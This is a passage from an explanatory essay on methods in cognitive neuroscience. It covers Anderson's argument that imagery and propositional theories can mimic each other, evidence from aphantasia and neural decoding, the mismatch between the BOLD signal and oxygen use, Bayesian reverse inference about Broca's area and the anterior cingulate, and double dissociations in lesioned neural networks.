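A theorist can then build a system in the second format that copies the first. The copy encodes each stimulus as the counterpart of the original representation. To transform it, the copy undoes $f$, applies $T$ and reapplies $f$. To respond, it undoes $f$ and applies $D$. With the operations written from right to left, the copy's processes are

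$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}.$$

Running all three on a stimulus gives

$$D^*T^*E^*(S) = D f^{-1} f\,T f^{-1} f\,E(S) = DTE(S),$$

because each $f^{-1}$ cancels the $f$ next to it. The copy gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. It also goes through matching steps in the same order, so if each step takes as long as the original one, the reaction times are the same too. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone can't show which format people use, much as average search times can't separate a serial scan from a parallel search with shared capacity.

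A very small image is enough to try this out. Take a grid of two rows and two columns, with 1 for a filled cell and 0 for an empty one. An L-shape fills three cells, and a quarter turn clockwise changes it like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The same L can be a list of statements about which cells are filled, written as (row, column): (1,1), (2,1) and (2,2). Here $f$ converts a grid into a list, and $f^{-1}$ fills in a grid from a list. Anderson's recipe for rotating the list is to fill in the grid, rotate it, and write down the filled cells again, which gives (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1). A shortcut is to replace each (row, column) with (column, 3 minus row). Then (1,1) becomes (1,2), (2,1) becomes (1,1), and (2,2) becomes (2,1), so the system gets the same three cells without drawing a grid.

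If a quarter turn takes one second and a half turn takes two seconds in both systems, nobody could tell them apart by timing them. Anderson was happy to accept that the list is then just the array in another notation. He thought that if two systems match step by step, the difference between them becomes almost meaningless at the level psychologists work at.

### Objections to the copying argument

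The assumption about time is open to doubt because Anderson's recipe needs three operations where the original needs one. If turning the grid takes a second, and filling it in and listing its cells take 0.2 seconds each, the copy needs 1.4 seconds per turn. Anderson had to assume that the copy's parts could run faster, and defended this by saying that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out. He also pointed out that there is usually a shortcut, as there is for the L. But a shortcut can have different timing from the original. For example, applying the rule to one cell after another takes longer for shapes with more filled cells, unlike turning the whole grid at once.

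Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny tested the effect of a shape's complexity and found that people took no longer to recognise polygons with 24 points than polygons with 6. This seems to favour something like an array. But Anderson noticed that the wrong answers for the complex polygons differed from the right ones at more points, so people could have succeeded by checking a smaller share of the shape. A system could also update all of its propositions at once.

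Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusion. Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption that an invertible mapping links the states of rival theories, and denied that a propositional model deserves equal credit just because it can account for data that support images. His point about the mapping seems right for many of the descriptions people might store, because Anderson's proof covers only descriptions that lose nothing relevant. For example, "a capital L lying on its side" leaves out the length of the foot, so many different arrays fit it and no $f^{-1}$ can recover the original. A person who stored only that description would make mistakes that a person with an array wouldn't.

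Kosslyn and colleagues complained that propositional models were ad hoc, because they mostly explained results afterwards, while image theories had led to new experiments. For example, people take longer to find a detail on an animal that they imagine as small. A propositional theorist can say that people call up fewer facts about a "small" animal. If so, the facts most closely associated with the animal should still come first, and people associate cats more closely with claws than with heads. Yet people who used an image found the head faster, because it is bigger, while those who weren't told to use an image were faster for the claws. This is good evidence against that propositional model. It doesn't refute Anderson, who agreed that experiments can rule out a particular pair of representation and process, but thought that this also rules out every other pair that makes the same predictions.

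The Canadian psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had insisted that researchers should study such pairs, but unlike Anderson he still favoured propositions. His later book *Seeing and Visualizing* contains a possible way to limit the copying. It separates what people know and intend from the constraints of the "cognitive architecture", the fixed machinery of the mind. If psychologists knew this architecture, they could reject a copy that needed operations the mind doesn't have or couldn't carry out fast enough. But it is difficult to learn about the architecture without relying on the disputed experiments.

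Anderson allowed that considerations other than behavioural fit, such as parsimony and efficiency, might help. If people store everything as propositions, memory for pictures and memory for words should follow the same laws, and a theory that repeatedly needed exceptions for pictures would stop being believable. The programming language Interlisp illustrates the point about efficiency. It had lists for symbols, arrays for spatial data and strings for text. Programmers could have stored an array as a list, but this would have been much slower. Anderson suspected that evolution had favoured separate formats for similar reasons. He thought that neither parsimony, which favoured one format, nor efficiency, which favoured three, could show whether any of the formats was a picture.

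Physiological data were a more promising exception. Anderson wrote that if a scientist opened the brain and found a grid of activity shaped like the imagined object, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain uses such a grid. He thought such a finding was possible in principle but unlikely.

### Imagining what would happen

Pylyshyn had a separate objection, which would apply even if no propositional copy existed. An imagined ball takes longer to fall from ten feet than from five because people know that a longer fall takes more time and make their image behave accordingly, not because mental images obey gravity. Psychologists call this tacit knowledge because people can use it without being able to state it. It can include mistakes. In unpublished experiments, Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their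 timing suggested that they wrongly expected heavier rings to fall faster, and Pylyshyn thought that imagined falls would probably show the same error.

The objection works well against the island experiment. The volunteers had instructions to scan from one object to another, and they knew that moving across a larger distance takes longer. They may have waited longer before pressing the button for more distant objects, however they had stored the map. The control group's results fit this explanation as well as they fit Kosslyn's. Nobody had asked those volunteers to scan, so they had no movement to simulate.

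Mental rotation is harder to explain this way. Shepard and Metzler asked for fast and correct answers, so anyone with a quicker method had a reason to use it. But the volunteers said they imagined the objects turning, and people who choose to do that may imagine a realistic speed. A psychologist could test this by changing what people believe about how fast the objects turn. If their reaction times also changed, at least part of the slope would come from their knowledge rather than the format of the image.

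### Looking for the picture in the brain

Part of the brain looks a little like Anderson's grid. In the early visual cortex, at the back of the head, neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. Kosslyn and other supporters of pictures therefore proposed that people use this map to imagine as well as to see. In a 1999 experiment, Kosslyn's group disturbed this region with magnetic pulses and found that people did worse on an imagery task. This is stronger evidence than a scan, because it suggests that the region contributes to the task. But the pulses could have disturbed a description stored there rather than a picture, or a process that people need to use the description.

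Other researchers have trained computer programs to recognise from brain scans which picture a person is looking at, then tested the programs on scans of people who are only imagining a picture. According to *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, this has worked in several studies, so seeing and imagining must produce partly similar patterns of brain activity. Some studies found these patterns in the early visual cortex and others in higher areas, perhaps because only some tasks call for fine detail.

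Decoding something from a visual area doesn't show that the area represents it as a picture. In *Decoding Sound and Imagery Content in Early Visual Cortex*, blindfolded volunteers listened to birdsong, traffic noise or a talking crowd. A program identified the sound from activity in their early visual cortex about 42 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The volunteers may have been picturing birds and cars, but the scans can't show whether they were.

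Recordings from single neurons show the overlap between seeing and imagining more directly. KIOS's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) reports on an experiment with 16 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from an area involved in recognising objects. When the patients closed their eyes and imagined an object they had seen, about 40 per cent of the neurons that had responded when they saw it became active again, roughly as strongly as before. Both theories predict this result. Anderson had already pointed out that supporters of the propositional theory expect seeing and imagining to share a format, because they think perception produces propositions.

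The brain scans are less consistent for mental rotation. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes a review which found that, across many imaging studies, researchers had reported nearly every brain area as involved. Some of those findings are probably unreliable, but people may also do the task in different ways.

### Rotation without images

The best evidence that people mentally rotate objects in different ways comes from people with aphantasia, who report that they can't form mental images voluntarily. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) estimates that they make up 1 to 4 per cent of the population. If people need conscious pictures to compare rotated objects, people with aphantasia should do badly at such comparisons.

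Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024), in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, gave a large group of people with aphantasia two rotation tasks, one with block shapes like those used in 1971 and one with drawings of a human figure. The people with aphantasia were slower than a control group but made fewer mistakes. In both groups, reaction times increased linearly with the angle of rotation. Most people in the control group said they had imagined the object turning, while those with aphantasia more often reported using logical rules. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024) gives an example of such a rule, which is that if the figure has its back to the viewer, its right hand is on the same side as the viewer's.

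People who say they don't rotate pictures also take longer in proportion to the angle, which is the result that made mental rotation famous. Their reports could be wrong, and it isn't obvious why following rules would produce this pattern. But faster people made more mistakes in the control group and fewer in the aphantasia group, which is at least some evidence that the two groups did the task differently.

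*Spatial transformation in mental rotation tasks in aphantasia* describes a similar case, a patient known as M.X. who lost his mental imagery. He judged rotated letters as accurately as other people, and his reaction times also rose with the angle. The experimenters also recorded electrical activity from his scalp. For normal letters, the signal linked to rotation changed with the angle, as it did in the control group. For mirror-reversed letters, it changed only in the control group, a difference that could not be seen in his reaction times alone.

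There are several explanations of how people with aphantasia manage. In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, the philosopher Ian Phillips suggests that many of them lack images of what objects look like but still have spatial imagery, a sense of where things are and how they are arranged. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) objects that this idea is underspecified, because it is unclear why a spatial representation that nobody experiences should count as imagery. *Artificial Phantasia* finds new support for the propositional account, since people with aphantasia tend to report verbal strategies. Another possibility is that they may have pictures that never become conscious.

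Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, looked for such pictures. They scanned people with and without aphantasia who were trying to imagine patterns. They could decode the content equally well in both groups from the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The groups differed when a program had to transfer what it had learned between seeing and imagining. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) gives the program's accuracy on this transfer as 43.9 per cent for the control group and 26.2 per cent for people with aphantasia, which wasn't reliably better than chance.

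Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, said in UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort", but ones too weak or distorted to become conscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, replied that activity which doesn't resemble perception shouldn't count as imagery. They disagree partly about what the word "imagery" means. But if Chang and colleagues are right, the brain's visual map can hold information about an imagined pattern in a different form from the one it uses for seeing. That would make activity in the map weaker evidence for mental pictures than Kosslyn's side had hoped.

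None of this shows what format people use when they mentally rotate something, because the volunteers in Chang's experiment imagined patterns without rotating them. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether people rotate a spatial copy of the object, a symbolic description or something in between. A more direct test would check whether activity on the visual map passes through the intermediate orientations during a rotation, and whether disrupting that activity halfway changes the answer. A positive result would be much closer to the grid that Anderson was willing to accept, especially if people with aphantasia solved the same problems without that activity.

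## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

Most of the brain scans in the dispute about mental images came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where in the brain a signal changes while a person does a task. Researchers often infer from this which mental process the person was using. But the scanner responds to oxygen in the blood, not to neurons. Even a direct measurement of neurons might not identify the process, because the neurons in one region may take part in many.

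### From neurons to a map

When neurons in a patch of brain tissue become more active, they use more oxygen. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen. As The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data* explains, this disturbs the magnetic field around it, which weakens the scanner's signal. Even so, an active region usually looks brighter on a scan, because nearby blood vessels widen and the extra blood brings in more oxygen than the neurons take up. This leaves less of the haemoglobin there without oxygen, so the signal rises. Neuroscientists call this signal BOLD, for blood-oxygen-level-dependent.

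A researcher who treats a brighter patch on a scan as a more active one assumes that neurons and blood vessels are linked in the same way in every region and condition. But The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* reports on a drug that changed this link by different amounts in different regions, so a scan taken under the drug could differ from a normal one even where the neurons were doing the same thing. According to a review, *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, the BOLD signal also follows the electrical effects of incoming messages and local processing more closely than it follows the spikes that neurons send to distant regions, so a region could appear active while sending out very little.

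A single BOLD value means little by itself, so researchers compare two tasks. They might scan people doing mental arithmetic and then judging whether a letter is a vowel, and subtract one signal from the other. This is Donders' subtraction applied to blood oxygen instead of time, and it again assumes that the harder task adds something without changing what the two tasks share. The coloured patches on a published brain map usually show where the difference was statistically reliable, so a region that was equally active in both tasks stays grey.

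### When blood oxygen and oxygen use disagree

In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (*Nature Neuroscience*, December 2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues tested the link between the BOLD signal and the energy that brain tissue uses. They scanned 40 healthy adults while they solved number puzzles such as "33, 38, 48, ?", where the gaps grow by five and the answer is 63. In the control task, the volunteers judged whether the first letter in a row was a vowel. Thirty of them also completed two more conditions, recalling events from their own lives and resting.

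Besides the BOLD signal, the researchers measured blood flow and estimated the share of the arriving oxygen that the tissue extracts. They could then calculate how much oxygen it used:

$$\text{oxygen use} = \text{blood flow} \times \text{oxygen content of arterial blood} \times \text{share extracted}.$$

In regions where the BOLD signal rose during the puzzles, blood flow rose by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent. The oxygen content of arterial blood hardly changes between tasks, so the share of oxygen extracted from the blood must have fallen by about 3 per cent ($1.031/1.065 \approx 0.97$). This is the textbook pattern, and it produced a 0.37 per cent rise in the BOLD signal.

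But nothing in the equation forces blood flow to rise faster than oxygen use. Some voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, had a higher BOLD signal when people recalled events and a lower one when they calculated. The average changes in these voxels, compared with the vowel task, were:

| | Blood flow | Oxygen use | Share extracted (from the equation) | BOLD signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling events | +5.9% | +3.5% | −2.3% | +0.32% |
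| Calculating | −0.5% | +1.7% | +2.2% | −0.29% |

A researcher with only the BOLD signal would have concluded that the tissue became less active during calculation, but by this estimate the tissue used more oxygen in both tasks.

Oxygen use appeared to move in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in about 40 per cent of the voxels whose signal changed reliably during the puzzles. The figure was 31 per cent where the signal rose and 66 per cent where it fell. The Technical University of Munich's press release, *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025), stated that 40 per cent of MRI signals "do not correspond to actual brain activity". That claim went further than the experiment, which estimated oxygen use and did not record neurons. The share also depended on the task. When people recalled events, only 12 per cent of the voxels with a rising signal showed the mismatch.

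The main objection is that the estimates of oxygen use are very noisy. If they were pure noise, half of them would have the wrong sign. If the true change in a voxel were a quarter as large as the standard error of the group's average, that average would still have the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann, Huth and Büchel, 2026) describes a simulation by Huth in which BOLD and oxygen use always changed in the same direction. With moderate noise, they still appeared to change in opposite directions in about 40 per cent of the simulated voxels.

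They then reanalysed the data from 38 of the 40 volunteers and classified a voxel only if the change in its oxygen use was statistically reliable:

| | Oxygen use moved the same way | Oxygen use moved the opposite way | No reliable change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD signal rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| BOLD signal fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Overall, they could not classify 77.2 per cent of the voxels, and only 5.4 per cent were reliably mismatched. Epp and colleagues had repeated their experiment with ten more people and again found a mismatch in 40 per cent of voxels. The repeat addresses a concern about combining scans with different voxel sizes, but not the objection about noise, because equally noisy estimates would give a similar percentage every time.

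The public reviews of *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* describe weaknesses in the reanalysis. A voxel without a reliable change may have had no change, or one too small to detect with 38 people. A reviewer also noted that Goltermann's group calculated oxygen use differently from the original researchers, who had chosen their method to reduce noise. Some of the uncertainty could therefore come from the reanalysis. Another reviewer cited earlier work that had traced apparent drops in oxygen use within activated regions to large veins. Consistent with that work, the mismatched voxels in the original paper had slightly more veins than the others.

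The case for distrusting a fall in the BOLD signal is stronger, because that mismatch survived the reanalysis. A different method also supports it. *Task-evoked deactivations* measured the brain's glucose use and found that, during one task, it rose in areas where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell. On present evidence, a rise in the signal is a reasonable sign of increased activity, although most voxels in the new data are too noisy to confirm it. A fall in the signal could reflect either a decrease or an increase in activity.

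A 2026 experiment on mice found a further ambiguity. Agnès Landemard, Matteo Carandini and colleagues recorded almost 19,000 neurons and measured blood volume with ultrasound. They found one group of neurons that fires more when a mouse is alert and another that fires less, as The Transmitter reports in *Arousal neurons’ activity explains brain’s blood flow dynamics in mice*. A model that treated the two groups separately predicted blood volume much better than the total firing rate did, in both waking and sleeping mice. But a given rise in blood volume could come from either group or from a mixture of both, so a scan doesn't show which type was firing, as Carandini points out in Technology Networks' *Two Neuron Types Could Explain Brain Imaging Signals*. If the same holds in people, nobody can work out each group's activity from blood flow alone, just as nobody can work out two unknown numbers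 from their sum.

### Broca's area and language

Even with a perfect measure of neural activity, researchers would still have to infer the mental process from the active region, a step called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described how they usually do this. They find that a region was active during their task, note that the same region was active in other studies when people used a certain process, and conclude that their own volunteers used that process too. Poldrack mentions a study in which a region linked with reward was more active in rats when they suckled pups than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

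As a piece of deductive logic this fails, in the same way as concluding from a wet street that it has rained. It would be valid only if the region were active in no other circumstances. But a wet street is still some evidence of rain, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence an active region provides. Let $X$ be the event that a person uses a certain process, and $Z$ the event that the region is active. Then

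$$P(X \mid Z) = \frac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}.$$

$P(X)$ is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the scan that the person is using the process. $P(X \mid Z)$ is the posterior, the probability after the scan has shown activity. The vertical bar means "given".

His example was Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists have long associated with language. He searched BrainMap, a database of results from 3,222 comparisons between tasks in 749 papers, for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide.

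| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in $166/869 = 19.1$ per cent of the language comparisons and $199/2{,}353 = 8.5$ per cent of the others. If a researcher thinks beforehand that the task is as likely to involve language as not, the posterior is

$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} = 0.69.$$

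The prior is lower, $869/3{,}222 = 0.27$, if it is set to the share of comparisons in the database that involved language. The posterior is then $166/365 = 0.45$, because 166 of the 365 comparisons with activity in the region involved language. A researcher who started from this prior and saw activity in Broca's area should still think that language is slightly less likely than not.

The evidence from the scan is the same in both calculations. It multiplies the odds of language by $0.191/0.085$, or about 2.3, a number called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and anything above 10 is strong. For different priors, a factor of 2.3 gives:

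| Probability of language before the scan | Probability after activity in Broca's area |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 27% | 45% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 90% |

Finding no activity is even less informative. It happened in 81 per cent of the language comparisons and 92 per cent of the others, so it lowers a prior probability of 50 per cent for language processing only to 47 per cent.

Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so many reverse inferences about it probably rest on weak evidence.

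### What a database adds, and where its base rates mislead

Before such databases existed, a researcher interpreting an active region could cite a few studies that found it active during the process of interest and overlook the rest. Poldrack later stressed that if a region is active during many mental processes, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them. Researchers can use a database to check whether this is true of a given region.

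The prior of 27 per cent is the share of comparisons in BrainMap that were about language. It depends on what psychologists chose to study and which papers got into the database, and has little to do with the person in the scanner. Someone reading a story is almost certainly using language, while someone watching a moving dot may not be. Poldrack noted that the prior should always depend on the task.

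The Bayes factor also depends on what else is in the database. For example, a region might be active in 19 per cent of language comparisons, 19 per cent of music comparisons and 5 per cent of all others. If music makes up 5 per cent of the non-language comparisons, the region is active in 5.7 per cent of the non-language comparisons, and the Bayes factor for language is 3.3. If researchers add music studies until music makes up half of the non-language comparisons, that 5.7 per cent rises to 12 per cent and the Bayes factor falls to 1.6, even though the brain region responds as it did before.

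BrainMap's labels also make this inference harder. "Language" covers everything from recognising letters to grammar, while psychologists usually want to know about something much narrower. Volunteers may also use language in experiments that aren't labelled that way, such as by silently naming what they see.

Researchers can strengthen a reverse inference by choosing a task that is very likely to involve the process, or by adding evidence from behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas, Joshua Greene's group took activity in several regions as a sign of emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save others than to disapprove of it, which suggests that those who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction. Poldrack thought the two results together made a better case than the scans alone, but he pointed out that inferences from behaviour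 have the same weakness.

Henson (2006) proposed a different way to use scans, which he called forward inference. Suppose that two tasks rely on the same mental process according to one theory, but not according to another. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity across the brain, that is evidence against the first theory. Researchers don't need to know what any of the regions do. But they can conclude only that the processes differ, and even that requires assuming that a single process wouldn't produce both patterns.

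### Pain and the anterior cingulate

*When Math Hurts* reports that people with strong anxiety about mathematics had more activity in a region associated with pain while they waited to do a maths problem, but not while they did it. It suggests that the anticipation is something like a painful experience, and acknowledges that this is a reverse inference. There was a much larger dispute about whether activity in another region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, can indicate pain. This region lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, above the fibres that join the two halves of the brain. It is active in studies of pain, but also in studies where people control their responses, choose between conflicting answers or notice something important.

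Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that to say what the region does, researchers need the probability of pain given activity there. They said earlier researchers had relied instead on studies in which pain activates the region, which show that activity is likely given pain. They estimated the probability of pain given activity with Neurosynth, an automated database of more than 10,000 fMRI studies that links the locations of activity reported in papers to the words the papers use.

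*The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, a later review, describes the result. Papers that often used "pain", "painful" or "noxious" reported activity in the region more consistently than papers that didn't. The same was not true of words for executive control (such as "working memory" and "effort"), conflict (such as "error" and "Stroop") or salience (such as "detection" and "visual"). Lieberman and Eisenberger concluded that pain was the best general description of what the region does.

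Ten researchers, including Poldrack and Neurosynth's creator, Tal Yarkoni, replied in *Pain in the ACC?* (Wager, Atlas and colleagues, 2016). They argued that the conclusion contradicted a large body of evidence that the region responds strongly when people are not in pain. They also sorted the studies in Neurosynth by hand, using their titles and abstracts. If a study reported activity in the region, the probability that it was about pain was only 12 per cent. The probability was 19 per cent for attention, 12 per cent each for emotion and memory, and 8 per cent for language.

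Sorting by hand matters because some words identify a paper's topic better than others. A paper that keeps using the word "pain" is nearly always about pain. The word "control" was on the list for executive control, but it also appears in any paper with a control group. Counting words therefore identifies studies of executive control less reliably, which would make a real link between executive control and the region look weaker than it is.

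Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, had already objected at length on his blog in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). After Lieberman and Eisenberger answered him, he repeated in *Still not selective* (2015) that nothing in Neurosynth supported their main conclusions. Lieberman and Eisenberger's formal answer to the ten researchers, *Reply to Wager et al*, called for adjusting the effects for hit rates and calculating posterior probabilities with "fair priors", presumably ones that don't favour widely studied topics.

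They were right that priors matter. If 4 per cent of the studies in the database were about pain (an invented figure), activity in the cingulate would raise the probability of pain from 4 to 12 per cent, a Bayes factor of about 3.3. With a prior of 50 per cent, the same factor would give a posterior of 77 per cent. So the 12 per cent is low partly because few of the studies are about pain, and it doesn't by itself show that the region has no special link with pain.

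But a special link in this sense is much weaker than the word "selective" suggests. In the invented example, activity in the region would be better evidence of pain than activity in Broca's area is of language, yet 88 per cent of the studies with activity there would still be about something else. An even prior also makes no sense for most people in a scanner, who aren't in pain. Wager and colleagues seem to have been right on the main question, because activity in this region during a new experiment gives little reason to conclude that the volunteers were in pain.

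They also doubted that one or two words could describe what a region with about 550 million neurons does. It may contain separate groups of neurons for pain and for difficult choices, or the same neurons may do something that both situations require. An abstract in *Book of Posters* describes one candidate for this shared function, adaptive control, which means weighing the options and choosing the best response to a possible harm or mistake. The abstract describes the evidence for this as still limited and reports scans of only 23 people, who faced a threat of electric shock, a confusing task and painful heat. An average over thousands of separate studies can't show whether the neurons are separate or shared, because the region would be active in all three conditions either way. Recording from individual neurons while the same person goes through all three could show which is true.

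### Decoding

Poldrack (2008) suggested that many mental processes may differ in their pattern of activity across regions rather than in whether any one region is active. A program called a classifier can learn such patterns. Researchers train it on scans with labels, such as "pain" and "memory", to find a rule that separates them, then test the rule on scans not used in training. Researchers used this method, called decoding, to identify imagined pictures from activity in the visual cortex.

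For example, a region with two voxels might have signals of 3 and 1 during pain, and 1 and 3 during memory. The average is 2 in both cases, so an ordinary comparison of the region's average signal would find no difference. A classifier can learn to subtract the second signal from the first and classify the activity as pain if the result is positive.

The output of a good classifier can be much stronger evidence than one active region, but Bayes' rule still applies. If a classifier is right on 90 per cent of painful trials and 90 per cent of the others, and only 10 trials in 100 are painful, it will label 9 painful trials and 9 painless ones as pain, so half of its "pain" labels will be wrong. A classifier can also choose only among the labels it has learned, so one trained only on pain and memory will label a frightened person's brain activity as one of the two. And it may have learned to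 detect something that accompanies pain, such as a change in breathing, which affects the oxygen in the blood.

If a classifier identifies what a person is looking at and no such side effect explains its success, the region contains that information, but the rest of the brain may not use it. The light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye carry all the visual information a person needs to recognise a friend, so a powerful enough program could identify the friend from those cells alone. That wouldn't show that the eye recognises faces. The brain still has to separate the features that identify the friend from changes in lighting, distance and angle, and a powerful classifier might do this separation itself. Some researchers therefore prefer simple classifiers that can only add up weighted signals. If one of those succeeds, the information is at least in a form that other neurons could easily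 use, though they may not.

The blindfolded volunteers whose early visual cortex held some information about birdsong and traffic noise, for example, may have recognised the sounds using only other parts of the brain. One way to look for evidence that the brain uses this information is to check whether the classifier's mistakes match the person's. If the pattern for birdsong looks more like the pattern for traffic on exactly the trials where the person answers "traffic", the pattern is more likely to matter for the answer. This is still a correlation, since a third region could send the same mistaken signal to both the visual cortex and the areas that produce the answer.

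Researchers would have stronger evidence that the brain uses the pattern if they could change it from birdsong to traffic, leave everything else alone, and have the person report hearing traffic. Magnetic pulses and electrodes are too imprecise to do this in people because they disturb many neurons at once, and damage from an injury is even less precise. Researchers who find information in a language model's activations also can't assume that the model uses it, but they can overwrite individual activations to test this.

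## Testing the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip

A brain injury, or lesion, is an unplanned intervention, so doctors could learn about the brain from injured patients long before anyone could scan it. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients whose cases show how researchers reason from such injuries. PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words, such as "table", but 13 per cent of abstract words, such as "justice". CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but 36 per cent of concrete ones.

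### What a pair of patients can show

PW's scores are a single dissociation, which doesn't by itself show that people read the two kinds of words with different mechanisms. Abstract words may be harder to read, so that any damage to a shared mechanism affects them first. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare this to a knee injury that stops a person from running but not from walking, although both need the knee.

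CAV's scores count against this explanation, because a patient who found abstract words harder would not read more of them than concrete ones. Together the two patients form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists long treated as the best evidence for separate mechanisms, or modules. They would infer that PW's injury had damaged a mechanism for abstract words and CAV's a mechanism for concrete words. This inference assumes that the mind consists of separable components and that damage to one leaves the others working as before. Medler and colleagues (2005) credit Martha Farah with naming this the "locality assumption".

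A weaker kind of double dissociation can come from a single mechanism. Suppose two tasks depend on the same resource, but a small loss of it lowers scores more on task B and a large loss lowers them more on task A. A mildly injured patient might score 90 per cent on A and 70 on B, and a badly injured patient 20 on A and 40 on B. The first patient does better on A than on B and the second does the reverse, but the first outscores the second on both tasks. Bullinaria warns against inferring modules from this pattern, known as a resource artefact. It can't explain PW and CAV, because a patient with more of a shared resource should do at least as well on both kinds of word, and PW read more concrete words than CAV but fewer abstract ones.

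### A double dissociation in one network

In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a small neural network to read 40 words, half of them concrete and half abstract. Letter units sent signals through ten intermediate units to 98 meaning units, which stood for features such as being soft or having legs. The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which helped turn a roughly correct meaning into the exact one. Another part of the network turned the meaning into the word's sounds. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features than abstract ones, an assumption from earlier theories of how people represent words.

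Plaut and Shallice then removed a random share of one set of connections and counted the words that the network still got right. They did this fifty times for each set of connections and each amount of damage. Two of the averages look much like the two patients:

| | Concrete words read | Abstract words read |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network, 20% of the connections from the letters removed | 53% | 25% |
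| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network, 70% of the connections to the clean-up units removed | 28% | 43% |

Plaut and Shallice's explanation is that an abstract word activates few meaning units, so the clean-up units receive little input and the word depends mostly on the signals from the letters. Damage to those signals therefore affects abstract words more, while the clean-up units can still correct many concrete ones. When severe damage disables the clean-up units, the network fails on most concrete words but can still read many abstract ones. In the undamaged network, the clean-up units did switch almost fully on or off for concrete words and stay about halfway for abstract ones. But they had also expected abstract words to be better organised by meaning than concrete words before the clean-up, and found the opposite.

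Plaut returned to this network in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Every word passes through the same units, so the network has no separate mechanisms for concrete and abstract words. But a neuropsychologist who tested the two damaged versions would, by the usual reasoning, infer one mechanism for each. Bullinaria replied that the two sites of damage clearly contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of words, and that they disagreed only about whether to call the sites modules. He is right that the double dissociation reveals a real difference between the sites. But it doesn't reveal what either site does, and the obvious guess, that one processes concrete words and the other abstract words, is wrong.

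Damage to a single site can also produce both patterns. Malharin and colleagues report that Plaut found this in his network, and they looked for it in a simpler one with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. When they removed connections between letters and meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Juola and Plunkett argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that cases like these are just the two tails of a bell curve, so someone who picks the most striking patients from a large group will find both extremes.

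Bullinaria's simulations suggest that this problem is worst in small networks, where losing a few connections can disrupt an output. In larger networks, the apparent double dissociations became single dissociations. Patients' injuries usually affect very many neurons, so chance is a less convincing explanation for their double dissociations than the division of labour in Plaut's averages. Chater concluded that double dissociation isn't a reliable general guide to the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case together with other evidence.

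### A processor with known wiring

Researchers can best check such reasoning on a device that somebody designed. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, used a simple electrical system as a test case. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a much more complex device, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical chip ran the Atari games console.

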